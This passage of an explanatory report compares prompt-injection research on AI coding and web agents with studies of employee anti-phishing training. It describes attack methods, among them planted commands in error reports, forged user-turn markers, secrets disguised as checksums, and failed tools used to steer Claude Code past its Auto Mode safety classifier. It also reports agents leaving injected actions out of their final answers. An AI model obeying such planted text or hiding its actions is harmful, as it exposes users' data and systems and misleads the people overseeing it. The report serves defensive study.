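If 100 agents complied and that was 85% of the total, there were about 118 attempts. If 100 was the number of attempts, 85 succeeded. The two figures may also come from separate tests. Another widely reported figure, 2,388, is the number of organizations with an exposed key that accepts fake reports. It includes organizations whether or not they use a coding agent that reads Sentry, so it is not a count of successful attacks.

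Tenet sells protection for AI agents, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the danger. It goes too far in claiming that the attack is invisible to every security control and can be caught only in the running agent. The agent still has to run a command, so a developer who reviews commands before approving them has a chance to stop it, and a sandbox with no access to passwords or outside networks would limit the harm. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that sandboxed agents still acted on the instructions, but the damage would depend on what each sandbox allowed.

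The agents reportedly ran the command even when their instructions warned them to ignore untrusted data. They may have treated the fix as part of their assigned work, trusted the official formatting, or been unable to tell which data to distrust. Tenet's reported results don't favor any of these explanations, because they include no comparison with the same command in a plain message or in a report without Sentry's formatting.

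Tenet informed Sentry on June 3. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry recommended middleware, meaning software that checks the data on its way to the agent.

Sentry has a point, because an error tracker has to store whatever text a crashing program produces, and a filter can't catch every sentence an agent might obey. Even so, Sentry's MCP server could separate the fields that outsiders can fill in from Sentry's own advice. Patel and Pai similarly recommend that all tools keep technical error codes separate from help text. Separating the fields would make it harder for an outsider to imitate Sentry, though it would not establish who wrote a crash report.

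Mozilla's 0din security team demonstrated a related attack on Claude Code. TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* describes a project whose visible files contained nothing malicious. A fake error message led the agent to run a command that fetched the harmful instruction from elsewhere. Claude Code treated this as routine recovery. This fits the training explanation well, but a single demonstration can't show how often agents do this or whether the same command would have failed without the error.

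### Errors that contain no command

An error can steer an agent even if it contains no instruction. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, demonstrated this in August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The user asked Claude Code to summarize a web page, and the agent tried to open it with its page-reading tool. The attacker's server replied only that it did not support the media type. Claude Code then switched to a general command-line downloader on its own, which gave the attacker more ways to continue the attack.

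| What the agent encountered | What it did next | Why that seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| The page-reading tool failed | Switched to a command-line downloader | Another tool might be able to read the page |
| The site led to an archive of encoded records and a program for decoding them | Refused to run the program and wrote its own decoder | It avoided running a stranger's program |
| The records were in the unpacked archive | Ran its decoder in that folder | The files it needed were there |

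The folder also contained a malicious file with the same name as a standard Python component. When the agent ran its own decoder, Python loaded that file and executed the attacker's code.

An agent chooses among the available ways to complete a task, and a failure makes one of them less attractive. Someone who controls which tools fail can therefore influence what the agent tries next, so the attacker did not have to persuade the agent to do anything harmful. The agent's refusal to run the supplied program had the same effect as a tool failure, because it made writing a new decoder the obvious alternative.

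Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, initially treated this as prompt injection. A reader then pointed out that the agent never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that it was "more of a confused environment attack". A bare error code contains no request or claim of authority, so neither deference to a person nor mistaking the server for the user can explain why an agent switches tools after receiving one.

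It also shows a limit of the instruction hierarchy. The failure accurately reflected the server's response, so an agent could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still choose the route the attacker wanted.

However, the demonstration supports only part of the training explanation. It shows that an agent will look for a way around an obstacle, but not that this tendency makes agents obey instructions planted in error messages.

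The reported success rates don't measure the effect of the error either. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports three variants of the attack, with five runs each and success rates between 60% and 80%. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. The rates also cover the entire chain, from the first request to the attacker's code running. In some runs, Claude Code used the command-line downloader without first encountering an error.

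These runs used Auto Mode, in which a safety classifier replaces requests for the user's approval. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it would make the mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to wunderwuzzi, an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in this mode, across 72 scenarios tested ten times each. The two results are compatible, since wunderwuzzi built a new attack from steps that each looked harmless. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told wunderwuzzi the behavior was working as designed and that Auto Mode was not a security guarantee.

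*Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, a blog post by fatherlinux (2026), describes an attempt to reproduce the attack using a similar website with a harmless payload. The test ran eight times on Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode. In six of those runs, the agent got around the failed fetch and downloaded the archive. The payload never ran, because the model noticed the suspicious file every time.

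When fatherlinux's own tool, Trentina, returned a security warning in place of the bare error, the agent did not try the downloader. The tool's description also instructed the model to obey such warnings, so the warning alone may not explain the result. But the result suggests that agents respond to the recommendation in a failure message as well as to the failure itself. Attackers can use this too. Fatherlinux describes another August demonstration, in which a researcher called veganmosfet had a server refuse requests and suggest a less secure tool, and reported a 60% success rate against the same model.

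## Which cues raise compliance when tested separately

Real attacks usually combine several cues, so their success doesn't show which cue mattered. To compare the three explanations, researchers have to change one feature of a planted instruction and leave its source, position, format and requested action alone. The explanations predict different results:

| Change to the planted instruction | Social pressure | Role confusion | Training on errors |
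|---|---|---|---|
| Add an official title or a deadline | Compliance rises | Little change | Little change |
| Make it look like the user's own message | Rises, as with any superior | Rises sharply | Little change |
| Make the action look like the next step of the task | Little change | Little change | Rises sharply |

The role confusion explanation would also predict higher compliance from official wording if that wording made a log line resemble a system message, but the probes of gpt-oss-20b make that resemblance unlikely.

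### Seven kinds of persuasion on copied websites

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser on 18 ordinary tasks, using copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted text where other people can write, such as in an email or a review, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the button or link in that text.

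Each planted text combined one of the seven principles of persuasion from the PNAS study with one of five tricks aimed at language models, such as a list of fake reasoning steps. The researchers tested the resulting 35 texts on each of the 18 tasks with six models, for 3,780 runs. The attack succeeded in 948 runs (25%), with the lowest rate for GPT-5 (13%) and the highest for DeepSeek-R1 (43%).

| Principle | Successes | Share of all successes | Success rate in 540 runs |
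|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 18.1% | 32% |
| Consistency (commitment) | 170 | 17.9% | 31% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 14.1% | 25% |
| Scarcity | 130 | 13.7% | 24% |
| Authority | 130 | 13.7% | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 11.9% | 21% |
| Unity | 99 | 10.4% | 18% |

An even split would give each principle 14.3% of the successes. Authority and scarcity, the principle behind deadlines, both came in slightly below that.

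These figures can't show whether authority adds anything, because every text used some principle, leaving no plain version for comparison. Wang's audit experiment, by contrast, included a neutral follow-up that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. Each principle also had only five texts, so the differences may reflect particular wordings. The authority texts claimed that the agent had to accept some terms before it could see the page's content, which made the click look like a step in the task as well as an order.

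Of the five tricks tested, an order to ignore all earlier instructions had the lowest success rate, at 15% of 756 runs. The other four succeeded in 20% to 31% of runs. This suggests that forceful wording alone doesn't make agents comply.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked when a notice was presented as an administrator's policy, but on a related task it reported a friendly offer of a shortcut as suspicious. Korgul and colleagues suggest that safety training prepares models better for friendly manipulation than for institutional language. That is possible, but two runs are weak evidence, especially since Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in one run and refused in another with an identical setup.

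### Buttons, and words borrowed from the task

Format had a much larger effect than the choice of principle. Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes and links for 213. Each task in the main experiment had only a button or only a link, so differences between tasks could explain some of that gap. To control for this, the researchers tested button and link versions of the same 35 texts on three models, using a single email task. Buttons succeeded about 52% of the time and links about 7%.

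The persuasive wording was the same in both versions, so social pressure doesn't explain the difference. A button may look more like one of the site's own controls. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that it had to click the button to reveal the email's content. Logs rarely contain buttons, but coding agents may similarly be more likely to follow a suggested command in a tool's usual format than a sentence requesting the same thing.

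Mentioning the user's task also raised compliance. For two tasks, the researchers changed at most a fifth of each planted text, replacing general phrases with ones that named what the user wanted to see and keeping the same principles of persuasion. Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food-delivery task.

The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 went from 9% to 43% on the calendar task but fell from 23% to 20% on the other, and GPT-5 barely changed on either. The paper calls these the two most vulnerable tasks, but their original success rates were far below the overall average, at 3% and 7%. The gain might be smaller on tasks where planted text already works well.

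### Authority against a plain instruction

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) included the plain version that the website experiment lacked. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini did 20 office tasks, such as looking up meetings or summarizing a report. The result of its first tool call contained an instruction to do something else, such as send the data to an outside address. For each task, Rashidi worded the instruction in four ways but kept the requested action the same.

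| Framing | How the text presented the instruction | Complied | Complied, if the agent read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The agent is now in a special mode | 15 of 20 | 15 of 19 |
| Authority | An official or urgent override | 12 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Helpful | A way to give the user a fuller answer | 11 of 20 | 11 of 19 |
| Neutral | A plain request | 5 of 20 | 5 of 18 |

Authority beat the neutral version by 35 percentage points, but with so few runs, chance could produce a large gap. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely that is. The two versions had 17 successes in 40 runs between them. If the framing made no difference, the probability that at least 12 of the 17 would fall in the authority group is

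P = Σ C(20, k) × C(20, 17 − k) / C(40, 17) ≈ 0.027, for k from 12 to 17

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The data suggest an effect but do not establish one, and whether the p-value crosses the significance threshold matters little. Leaving out the runs in which the agent never read the text lowers the p-value to about 0.044. Fisher's test also assumes the runs are independent, although both versions used the same 20 tasks. A paired test would give a p-value between about 0.016 and 0.14, depending on the number of tasks in which the agent obeyed both versions.

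It's also unclear whether authority caused the difference. The helpful version worked almost as well, so the neutral version may have done badly because it gave the agent no reason to comply. The authority texts mixed official language with urgency, and the versions differed in length.

Rashidi tested each framing only against authority and reports that no comparison reached significance. The largest gap, however, was between the persona and neutral framings. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for that gap, which stays below 0.05 after correcting for all six possible comparisons. A developer would normally be the one to tell an agent that it is in a new mode, so this result fits role confusion at least as well as deference to rank.

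With 20 runs per version, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. It would have needed about 330 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, which is how much authority raised compliance in the PNAS study.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied with the authority version in 20 runs. It called at least one tool in eleven of those runs, but in the other nine it called none and so never saw the text.

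Official wording more clearly affects the answers models give to questions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that added a wrong answer to each question and varied only the description of that answer's source. In all five open-weight models, a hesitant description changed the fewest answers and a claim that the source was verified changed the most. The experiment tested each description on 320 to 1,813 questions, depending on the model. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the note about the source overturned 45–88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models.

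A false statement can lead a coding agent to take the wrong action even when it contains no explicit instruction. For example, an agent that believes a false diagnosis in a build log may apply the wrong fix.

### Urgency by itself

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing urgency alone. The researchers planted an instruction in the description of an MCP tool available to an agent. The instruction was to finish the user's task and then send a record of the conversation to a logging tool that the attacker controlled. The researchers started with the bare instruction and added a statement of when to act, a reason for acting, some form of pressure, or a combination of these.

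| Added to the bare instruction | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| When to act | 26% |
| Pressure (urgency) | 27% |
| A reason (compliance with rules) | 30% |
| A reason and pressure | 34% |
| When to act and a reason | 58% |
| When to act and pressure | 62% |
| All three | 67% |

Urgency was the most effective of five kinds of pressure, which also included stating an obligation and citing a policy. It more than doubled the success rate. Stating when the step should happen raised the rate almost as much, although it isn't a form of social pressure.

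Timing and pressure together succeeded 62% of the time, compared with the roughly 41% expected if their effects simply added up. Pressure evidently works better when the agent can see where the requested action fits into its work. In the earlier study of websites that help before they attack, the deadline also mattered a great deal in combination with other cues.

These figures come from GPT-4o alone. Each is the best result among several variants, and each variant had only three wordings, so picking the best favors variants that got a lucky wording. Tool descriptions also carry more authority than tool output, so urgency might add less in a build log. The VATS experiments put urgency in tool output, and a moderate amount did not make an error message more effective.

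### Early and late in the run

Rashidi also moved the authority version from the first tool result to later ones.

| Result containing the planted text | Complied | Runs in which the agent read it | Compliance in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% |

Compliance fell mostly because no task needed more than three tools and the agent often finished before seeing the later text. It also fell among the seven runs in which the agent did see that text, but seven are too few to rely on. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between the first and third results.

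Rashidi suggests that harmless results give the agent a clearer sense of its task, which makes a later injected instruction seem out of place. The tasks that needed more tools may also have differed in other ways. Either way, short office tasks are poor predictors of how coding agents behave, since coding agents can work through hundreds of tool results and will often reach text planted late in a run.

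The location of planted text can also matter because the task directs the agent there. On the copy of LinkedIn, planted text worked best overall in the profile section that the tasks asked about, and it almost never worked in an unrelated post. Here too, some agents may not have read the post.

### Text that seems to come from the user

Imitating the user raises compliance much more than shouting does. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, compared several attacks on AgentDojo's office tasks. Each figure below covers the same 949 pairs of user task and planted task.

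| Planted text | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Emphatic order to ignore earlier instructions | 3% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| The same order with forged role markers | 17% | 32% | 17% | Not tested |
| Message signed with the user's name | 38% | 22% | 20% | 42% |

The second and third rows make the best comparison because they use the same order with and without forged markers. These markers copy the ones that separate one message from the next, so the planted request appears to begin a new turn by the user. Adding them raised success by 13 to 23 percentage points. Role confusion directly predicts this increase. Deference to authority doesn't explain it well, because the emphatic order alone did little better than a bare note.

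The signed message is harder to interpret because it is longer and more polite, and it also tells the agent to do the planted task before the user's own. To test that last feature, Lee and colleagues took the bare note and added sentences telling the agent to do the planted task first and then resume its work. Success rose from about 3% to between 17% and 25%. This seems to support the idea that agents follow whatever looks like the next step, but the added sentences are also written in the first person as the user, so they imitate a trusted role as well.

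The study mainly aimed to find out whether users would notice the attack. When the signed message worked, the agent's final answer left out the extra action in roughly 50% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that returned to the user's task after carrying out the planted one usually reported only on the user's task. A developer who reads only the final answer could miss the attack.

### Instructions that pass as part of the job

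A planted instruction can also be worded so that it doesn't look like an order. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent to summarize a web page containing text meant to make it reveal a secret value. GPT-4o ignored all ten openly worded attacks, each tried 20 times. One of them combined authority with a deadline by posing as an urgent request from an IT audit, and it also failed every time on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1.

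The researchers then presented the secret as a routine part of the request the agent was preparing. GPT-4o revealed it in all 20 trials when the page called it a checksum, and in all 20 when the page called it a configuration setting. Removing the agent's instruction to keep the secret raised the success rate of the disguised attacks only from 32% to 38%, which could be chance. The model apparently didn't treat including the secret in the request as disclosing it, so the attack didn't need to persuade the model to break a rule.

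But small changes in wording could undo the effect. Five paraphrases of the checksum version had success rates from 0% to 100%, and thirteen new pages built on the same idea failed in all 130 trials. A planted instruction that looks like part of the job can be very effective, but these results don't show how to predict when it will be.

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) brought this kind of test closer to coding by converting three existing agent benchmarks into 183 attacks. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the researchers planted text in ordinary records such as a line of a data file, a comment in a configuration file, or a commit message. Without any defense, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the planted text in 44% to 50% of attacks, depending on the benchmark.

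Some attacks altered a step the agent was already going to take, such as the amount of a payment the user had requested. Others added a new step, such as sending someone a password. On AppWorld, a test for personal assistants, altering a step worked more often. The agent was going to make the payment anyway, so only the amount could look wrong. Putting the planted text in a record that the task required made no consistent difference. Compliance may therefore depend more on how well the requested action fits the task than on how relevant the surrounding record is.

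The comparison is limited because AppWorld supplied only 36 attacks that altered a step and 15 that added one. The wording was also not matched between the two groups, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model under attack, wrote the planted texts itself and revised each one for up to twelve rounds to find a version that worked.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the cues by how well the evidence supports an effect, not by the size of the effect.

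| Cue | Main study and size | Success without and with the cue | What it failed to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation of a trusted role | Lee and colleagues, 949 task pairs on each of three models | 3–9% → 17–32% with forged markers | One wording, on older models |
| 2. Fit with the task | Korgul and colleagues, 210 runs per version on each of two tasks | 3% → 19% and 7% → 17% | How typical the two tasks were |
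| 3. Position | Rashidi, 20 runs per position | 20% in the second result, 60% in the first | Whether the agent read the text |
| 4. Authority wording | Rashidi, 20 runs per version | 25% → 60% | Urgency, length and having any reason to comply |
| 5. Urgency wording | Hu and colleagues, three wordings per variant on one model | 12% → 27% | Selection of the best variant; text was in a tool description |
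| 6. Error format | Patel and Pai's VATS, 12 successful results and 4 errors | 17% → 50% | Chance, and differences between the requests |

The evidence is strongest for role imitation because the comparison kept the wording almost constant over thousands of runs. The thousand runs on gpt-oss-20b, which kept the command fixed and changed only its wrapper, also support it. Several different kinds of experiment support fit with the task, but each had to change the text to change the fit. The evidence is weakest for error format because the only direct test was very small, but no one has shown that error format has no effect.

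None of these studies shows whether authority and urgency still raise compliance when everything else is equal. An experiment on coding agents could settle this by planting the same request in the same line of a build log, worded either plainly or officially and presented either as the fix for the failure or as unrelated to it. If official wording raised compliance equally in both settings, agents would be deferring to authority itself. If it did so only when the request looked like the fix, as the results on timing and pressure hint, authority would mainly strengthen an instruction the agent already had some reason to follow.

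## What anti-phishing training has done for people

People respond to many of the same cues as agents, and employers have spent about twenty years trying to train them to resist. In controlled workplace studies, teaching people the warning signs of phishing emails has helped only a little, though some smaller or less controlled studies found much larger gains. The small effect in the controlled studies suggests that not knowing the signs isn't the main reason people click.

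### Annual courses and embedded training

Large employers commonly use two forms of training. One is an annual course of videos and quizzes on computer security that every employee has to finish. The other is embedded training, in which the employer sends its own staff a simulated phishing email. Only those who click the link get a lesson, on a page that explains the trick and the signs they missed. The theory is that people learn best right after a mistake.

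Changes in click rates over time can be a badly misleading measure of embedded training, because some lures draw far more clicks than others. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a large trial in which 30.8% of recipients clicked on a lure about vacation policy and 1.8% on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

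A control group solves this problem. Its members get the same lures in the same months but no training, so a difference between the groups comes from the training, not the emails.

### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

The trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, and covered 19,789 employees. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups, which differed in what people saw after clicking:

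- an error page that did not mention phishing (the control group);
- a page of general tips;
- a general question-and-answer exercise;
- a page about the email they had just clicked on;
- an exercise about that email.

Employees in the four training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, with a 95% range of about 5% to 14%. In absolute terms the average difference was 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14% to about 12%. The results for seven of the lures show how small that is next to the differences between emails:

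| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training was proportionally most effective against the login email, which few people fell for anyway, but it did almost nothing to stop the vacation email from fooling nearly a third of people.

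The 1.7 points probably understate how much the lesson helped people who saw it. Fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, so about nine in ten people in the training groups had not seen a lesson when the second month began. The error page may also have narrowed the gap by making some people in the control group suspicious. But an employer deciding whether to pay for such a program needs the average over the whole workforce, which is small.

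Resisting one phishing email was a poor predictor of resisting the next. By the end of the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one, and hundreds of them had avoided seven before falling for the eighth. Embedded training teaches people only after they click, which would be too late in a real attack.

Ho and colleagues also studied the hospital's annual course. Every employee had to take it, so there was no untrained group, and they compared people by how recently they had finished. Those who had finished recently clicked about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. The course could still have helped if its benefit lasted for years. But in earlier studies, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months, so if the course worked, people who had just taken it should have had some advantage.

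### Ten seconds on the training page

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although script-blocking software may have caused some of those readings. Employees finished only 24% of the sessions. Boredom from repetition doesn't seem to be the reason, since they finished 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones.

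The few people who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received one but did not complete it. This may be self-selection, because people who finish an optional security exercise may already be more careful with email.

Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against that explanation. Finishing a static page was also optional, yet people who finished one clicked about as often afterwards as people who closed it. But finishing a static page only required pressing a button at the bottom, while finishing an exercise required answering every question, so finishing an exercise may have been a better sign that someone was already careful. Randomly requiring some employees to complete the exercise would settle whether the exercise itself reduces clicking.

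More training did not reliably help. Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later phishing email. The analysis adjusted for how often people had already failed phishing tests, but those who complete several lessons may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the lessons may not have caused the increase.

### A replication at a financial technology firm

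*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory training in a study of 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm. About half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest did the same and then practiced on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 got no training until the study was over. Everyone received one simulated phishing email within three months.

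| | Control group | Trained employees |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the link | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Reported the email | 8.9% | 9.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The practice exercises didn't produce a significant improvement over the videos alone either.

The control group was so small that this is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. The approximate 95% range for the effect on clicks runs from a reduction of 2.1 points to an increase of 3.5. The hospital's 1.7-point reduction falls inside that range, so the two studies are compatible, but the firm's result makes a large benefit unlikely.

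Rozema and Davis also graded their lures with the NIST Phish Scale, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect. The scale combines the number of visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and odd addresses, with how well the email's story fits the recipient's work.

| Warning signs | Weak fit with work | Medium fit | Strong fit |
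|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. An employer could therefore halve its reported click rate by sending easy tests instead of hard ones.

Rozema and Davis see this as the first large validation of the scale in a workplace, but their grades don't follow the scale's grid closely. The emails they called easy had 13 to 17 warning signs, and those they called hard had 14 to 18. Two of the hard emails had many warning signs and a poor fit with employees' work, which should have made them easy. The result confirms that some lures are much more effective than others, but it is weaker evidence that the scale can identify them in advance.

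Training may have helped more with hard phishing emails than with easy ones. Its estimated effect was 9 to 10 points more favorable on the hard emails, partly because it seemed to increase clicks on the easy ones. Rozema and Davis do not count this difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold. Only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, so another study would need to confirm the pattern.

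### The lesson or the reminder?

Even when embedded training works, it may not be because of what it teaches. A person who clicks on a simulated phishing email also learns that such emails are going around and that their employer is watching. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects from the effect of the teaching.

Researchers worked with a Swiss company that sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks in 2021. Employees failed if they entered login details on the fake site, not if they only clicked. Some employees who failed saw a training page at once, and others got an email about it the next morning. Another group got only a warning, copied to their manager, that a second failure would mean mandatory training. Employees in the control group who failed never learned that they had.

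The table covers people who failed at least once, about 130 to 150 in each group.

| Response to a failure | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning only | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once, plus warning | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Each kind of response reduced repeat failures compared with no response. The warning, which taught nothing about phishing, worked about as well as the training page at stopping people from entering their details, and better at stopping them from clicking. Adding the training page to the warning produced no detectable gain. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder.

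These results rest on small numbers of people. The training page's clearest advantage over no response was in the last column, where 7.9% is ten people and 0.7% is one. Groups this small could also hide a modest benefit from the lesson. No group received a plain reminder without a lesson or a threat, so the warning may have worked because people feared the manager or because it renewed their alertness.

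Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support the reminder explanation. Almost all who remembered the training page said they hadn't read it, often because they lacked time. The few who had read it said they already knew what it told them, although they had fallen for all three emails. One employee blamed the volume of email, saying "You just click: Next, next, next". A few had misunderstood the exercise, and one thought the company's IT department had built the training page to protect staff from real attacks.

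The effect of a reminder should also fade with time. In an earlier trial with 14,000 employees, some of the same researchers sent eight emails over 15 months and found that people who received embedded training failed more often than those who didn't. Lain and colleagues suggest those emails were too far apart for a reminder to last from one to the next. That could explain why the earlier trial found no benefit, but not why trained employees did worse.

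### People who click again

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied how clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a lesson affects a person's response to the next one. They used records from a US university, which sent 17 such emails to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020.

Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap has nothing to do with the lesson, because some people are always more likely to click. Hydari and colleagues used two adjustments to remove such differences. They first gave each response a weight:

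weight = P(response | background) / P(response | background and past behavior)

They multiplied these ratios over all the emails a person had received so far. This gave more weight to a click from someone whose history made it unlikely, which made clickers and non-clickers more alike in their past behavior. The other adjustment added facts about each person to the model, such as their response to their first email, to stand in for lasting differences in susceptibility.

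Clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 7.1 percentage points with both adjustments, and by 1.4 points with only the adjustment for lasting differences. Hydari and colleagues regard these as plausible upper and lower bounds. They suggest that clicking without consequences may embolden people.

Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so this estimate combines the effect of the lesson with the effect of having clicked. Any lasting difference between people that the model missed would also push the estimate up. For both reasons, the estimate doesn't prove that the lessons backfire. The hospital trial separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking by showing an error page instead of a lesson to some of the people who clicked, and there the lessons helped slightly.

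The increase was 4.1 points if the next email had none of the same persuasion cues and 11.1 points if its cues were identical. People who fall for an urgent request, for example, seem especially likely to fall for another one.

The increase also varied with the design of the page. It was 6.2 points after a page with none of the design features that the researchers recorded, 1.3 points when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited, and about zero when the page also urged people to report suspicious messages. The increase was slightly larger when the page highlighted the warning signs in the email, a standard teaching method. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the university did not assign the designs at random and 17 emails offer few combinations of lure and page.

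### The case for training

Defenders of training can fairly reply that a page most people close within ten seconds is a poor test of teaching. The hospital trial measured the effect of a commercial program as an employer deployed it, not how much people can learn. In laboratory studies, where volunteers have spent as long as 15 minutes on the material, training has usually made them better at recognizing phishing. Ho and colleagues themselves give this difference in attention as one reason laboratory results look so much better.

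Requiring people to finish the training has had mixed results. At the financial technology firm, everyone in the trained groups had completed the course, and it had no detectable effect. In the Swiss study, supervisors had to make sure that employees in one group completed the next-day training within a week. That group had one of the lowest rates of repeat failure, but it did not do significantly better than the group that saw an optional page immediately. Mandatory training for people who had failed twice brought no further improvement, but the main comparison included only about twenty such people.

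*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

That is far more than the hospital achieved, but Tóth and colleagues compared the company's results with its own from January, before the training began, not with those of an untrained group. Success rates for their 31 email templates ranged from zero to 36%, and different groups of employees received different templates. The company also held a security session for all staff in June. The training may well have helped, but the study can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

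Other training tries to change how people handle email instead of teaching them more warning signs. In a 2017 experiment, Matthew Jensen and colleagues studied 355 students, faculty and staff at a US university who already received regular guidance on rules and warning signs. Some participants got more training of this kind. Others got what the researchers called mindfulness training, which taught them to stop, think about the request in a message and check it before responding. Ten days after the training, the researchers sent the participants a simulated phishing email.

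In Robinson's *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training*, 7.5% of the mindfulness group fell for the phishing test, compared with 11.8% after conventional training and about 24% with no training. Both methods did much better than anything in the hospital trial. But the study had so few participants that the gap between the two kinds of training probably amounts to fewer than ten people, and we can't tell from a single test after ten days whether people had learned a lasting skill or just still remembered the training.

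*Learning Not to Take the Bait*, a follow-up with 453 undergraduates, used a longer interval, with simulated attacks one week and eight weeks after training and an identification test at ten weeks. Students with mindfulness training were less susceptible to the attacks than those who had learned rules, better at telling phishing from legitimate email, and more cautious. These results make mindfulness the most promising of the methods, and they fit the Swiss employees' account of knowing the signs but not looking for them. A trial on the scale of the hospital's, with a control group and ordinary working conditions, would show whether the advantage holds when people have a lot of email to handle.

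Click rates also don't measure reporting, which training could improve. If one employee reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can remove it from everyone else's inbox. At the financial technology firm, half of the people who reported an email did so within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click.

So far, training seems to have only a small effect on reporting. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked and seen a lesson were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next email, and the overall reporting rate was 5.6%. The financial technology firm's trained employees also reported 0.8 points more often than its control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the Swiss company offered a box of chocolates for each correct report, the number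 of reports did not change.

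## Training agents to distrust planted instructions

An AI company can train a model far more intensively than an employer can train its staff. It can put the model through many thousands of attacks, adjust it after each batch and repeat the process when somebody finds a new attack. Unlike an employee, the model can't skip the training. It is less clear whether this teaches the model to judge text by its source. Ye and colleagues believe that current models have learned only to recognize known attacks.

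### Conflicting instructions and a reward

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in a 2024 paper and trained a model to follow it. The original ranking had three levels (system, user and tool), and OpenAI later added one for developers.

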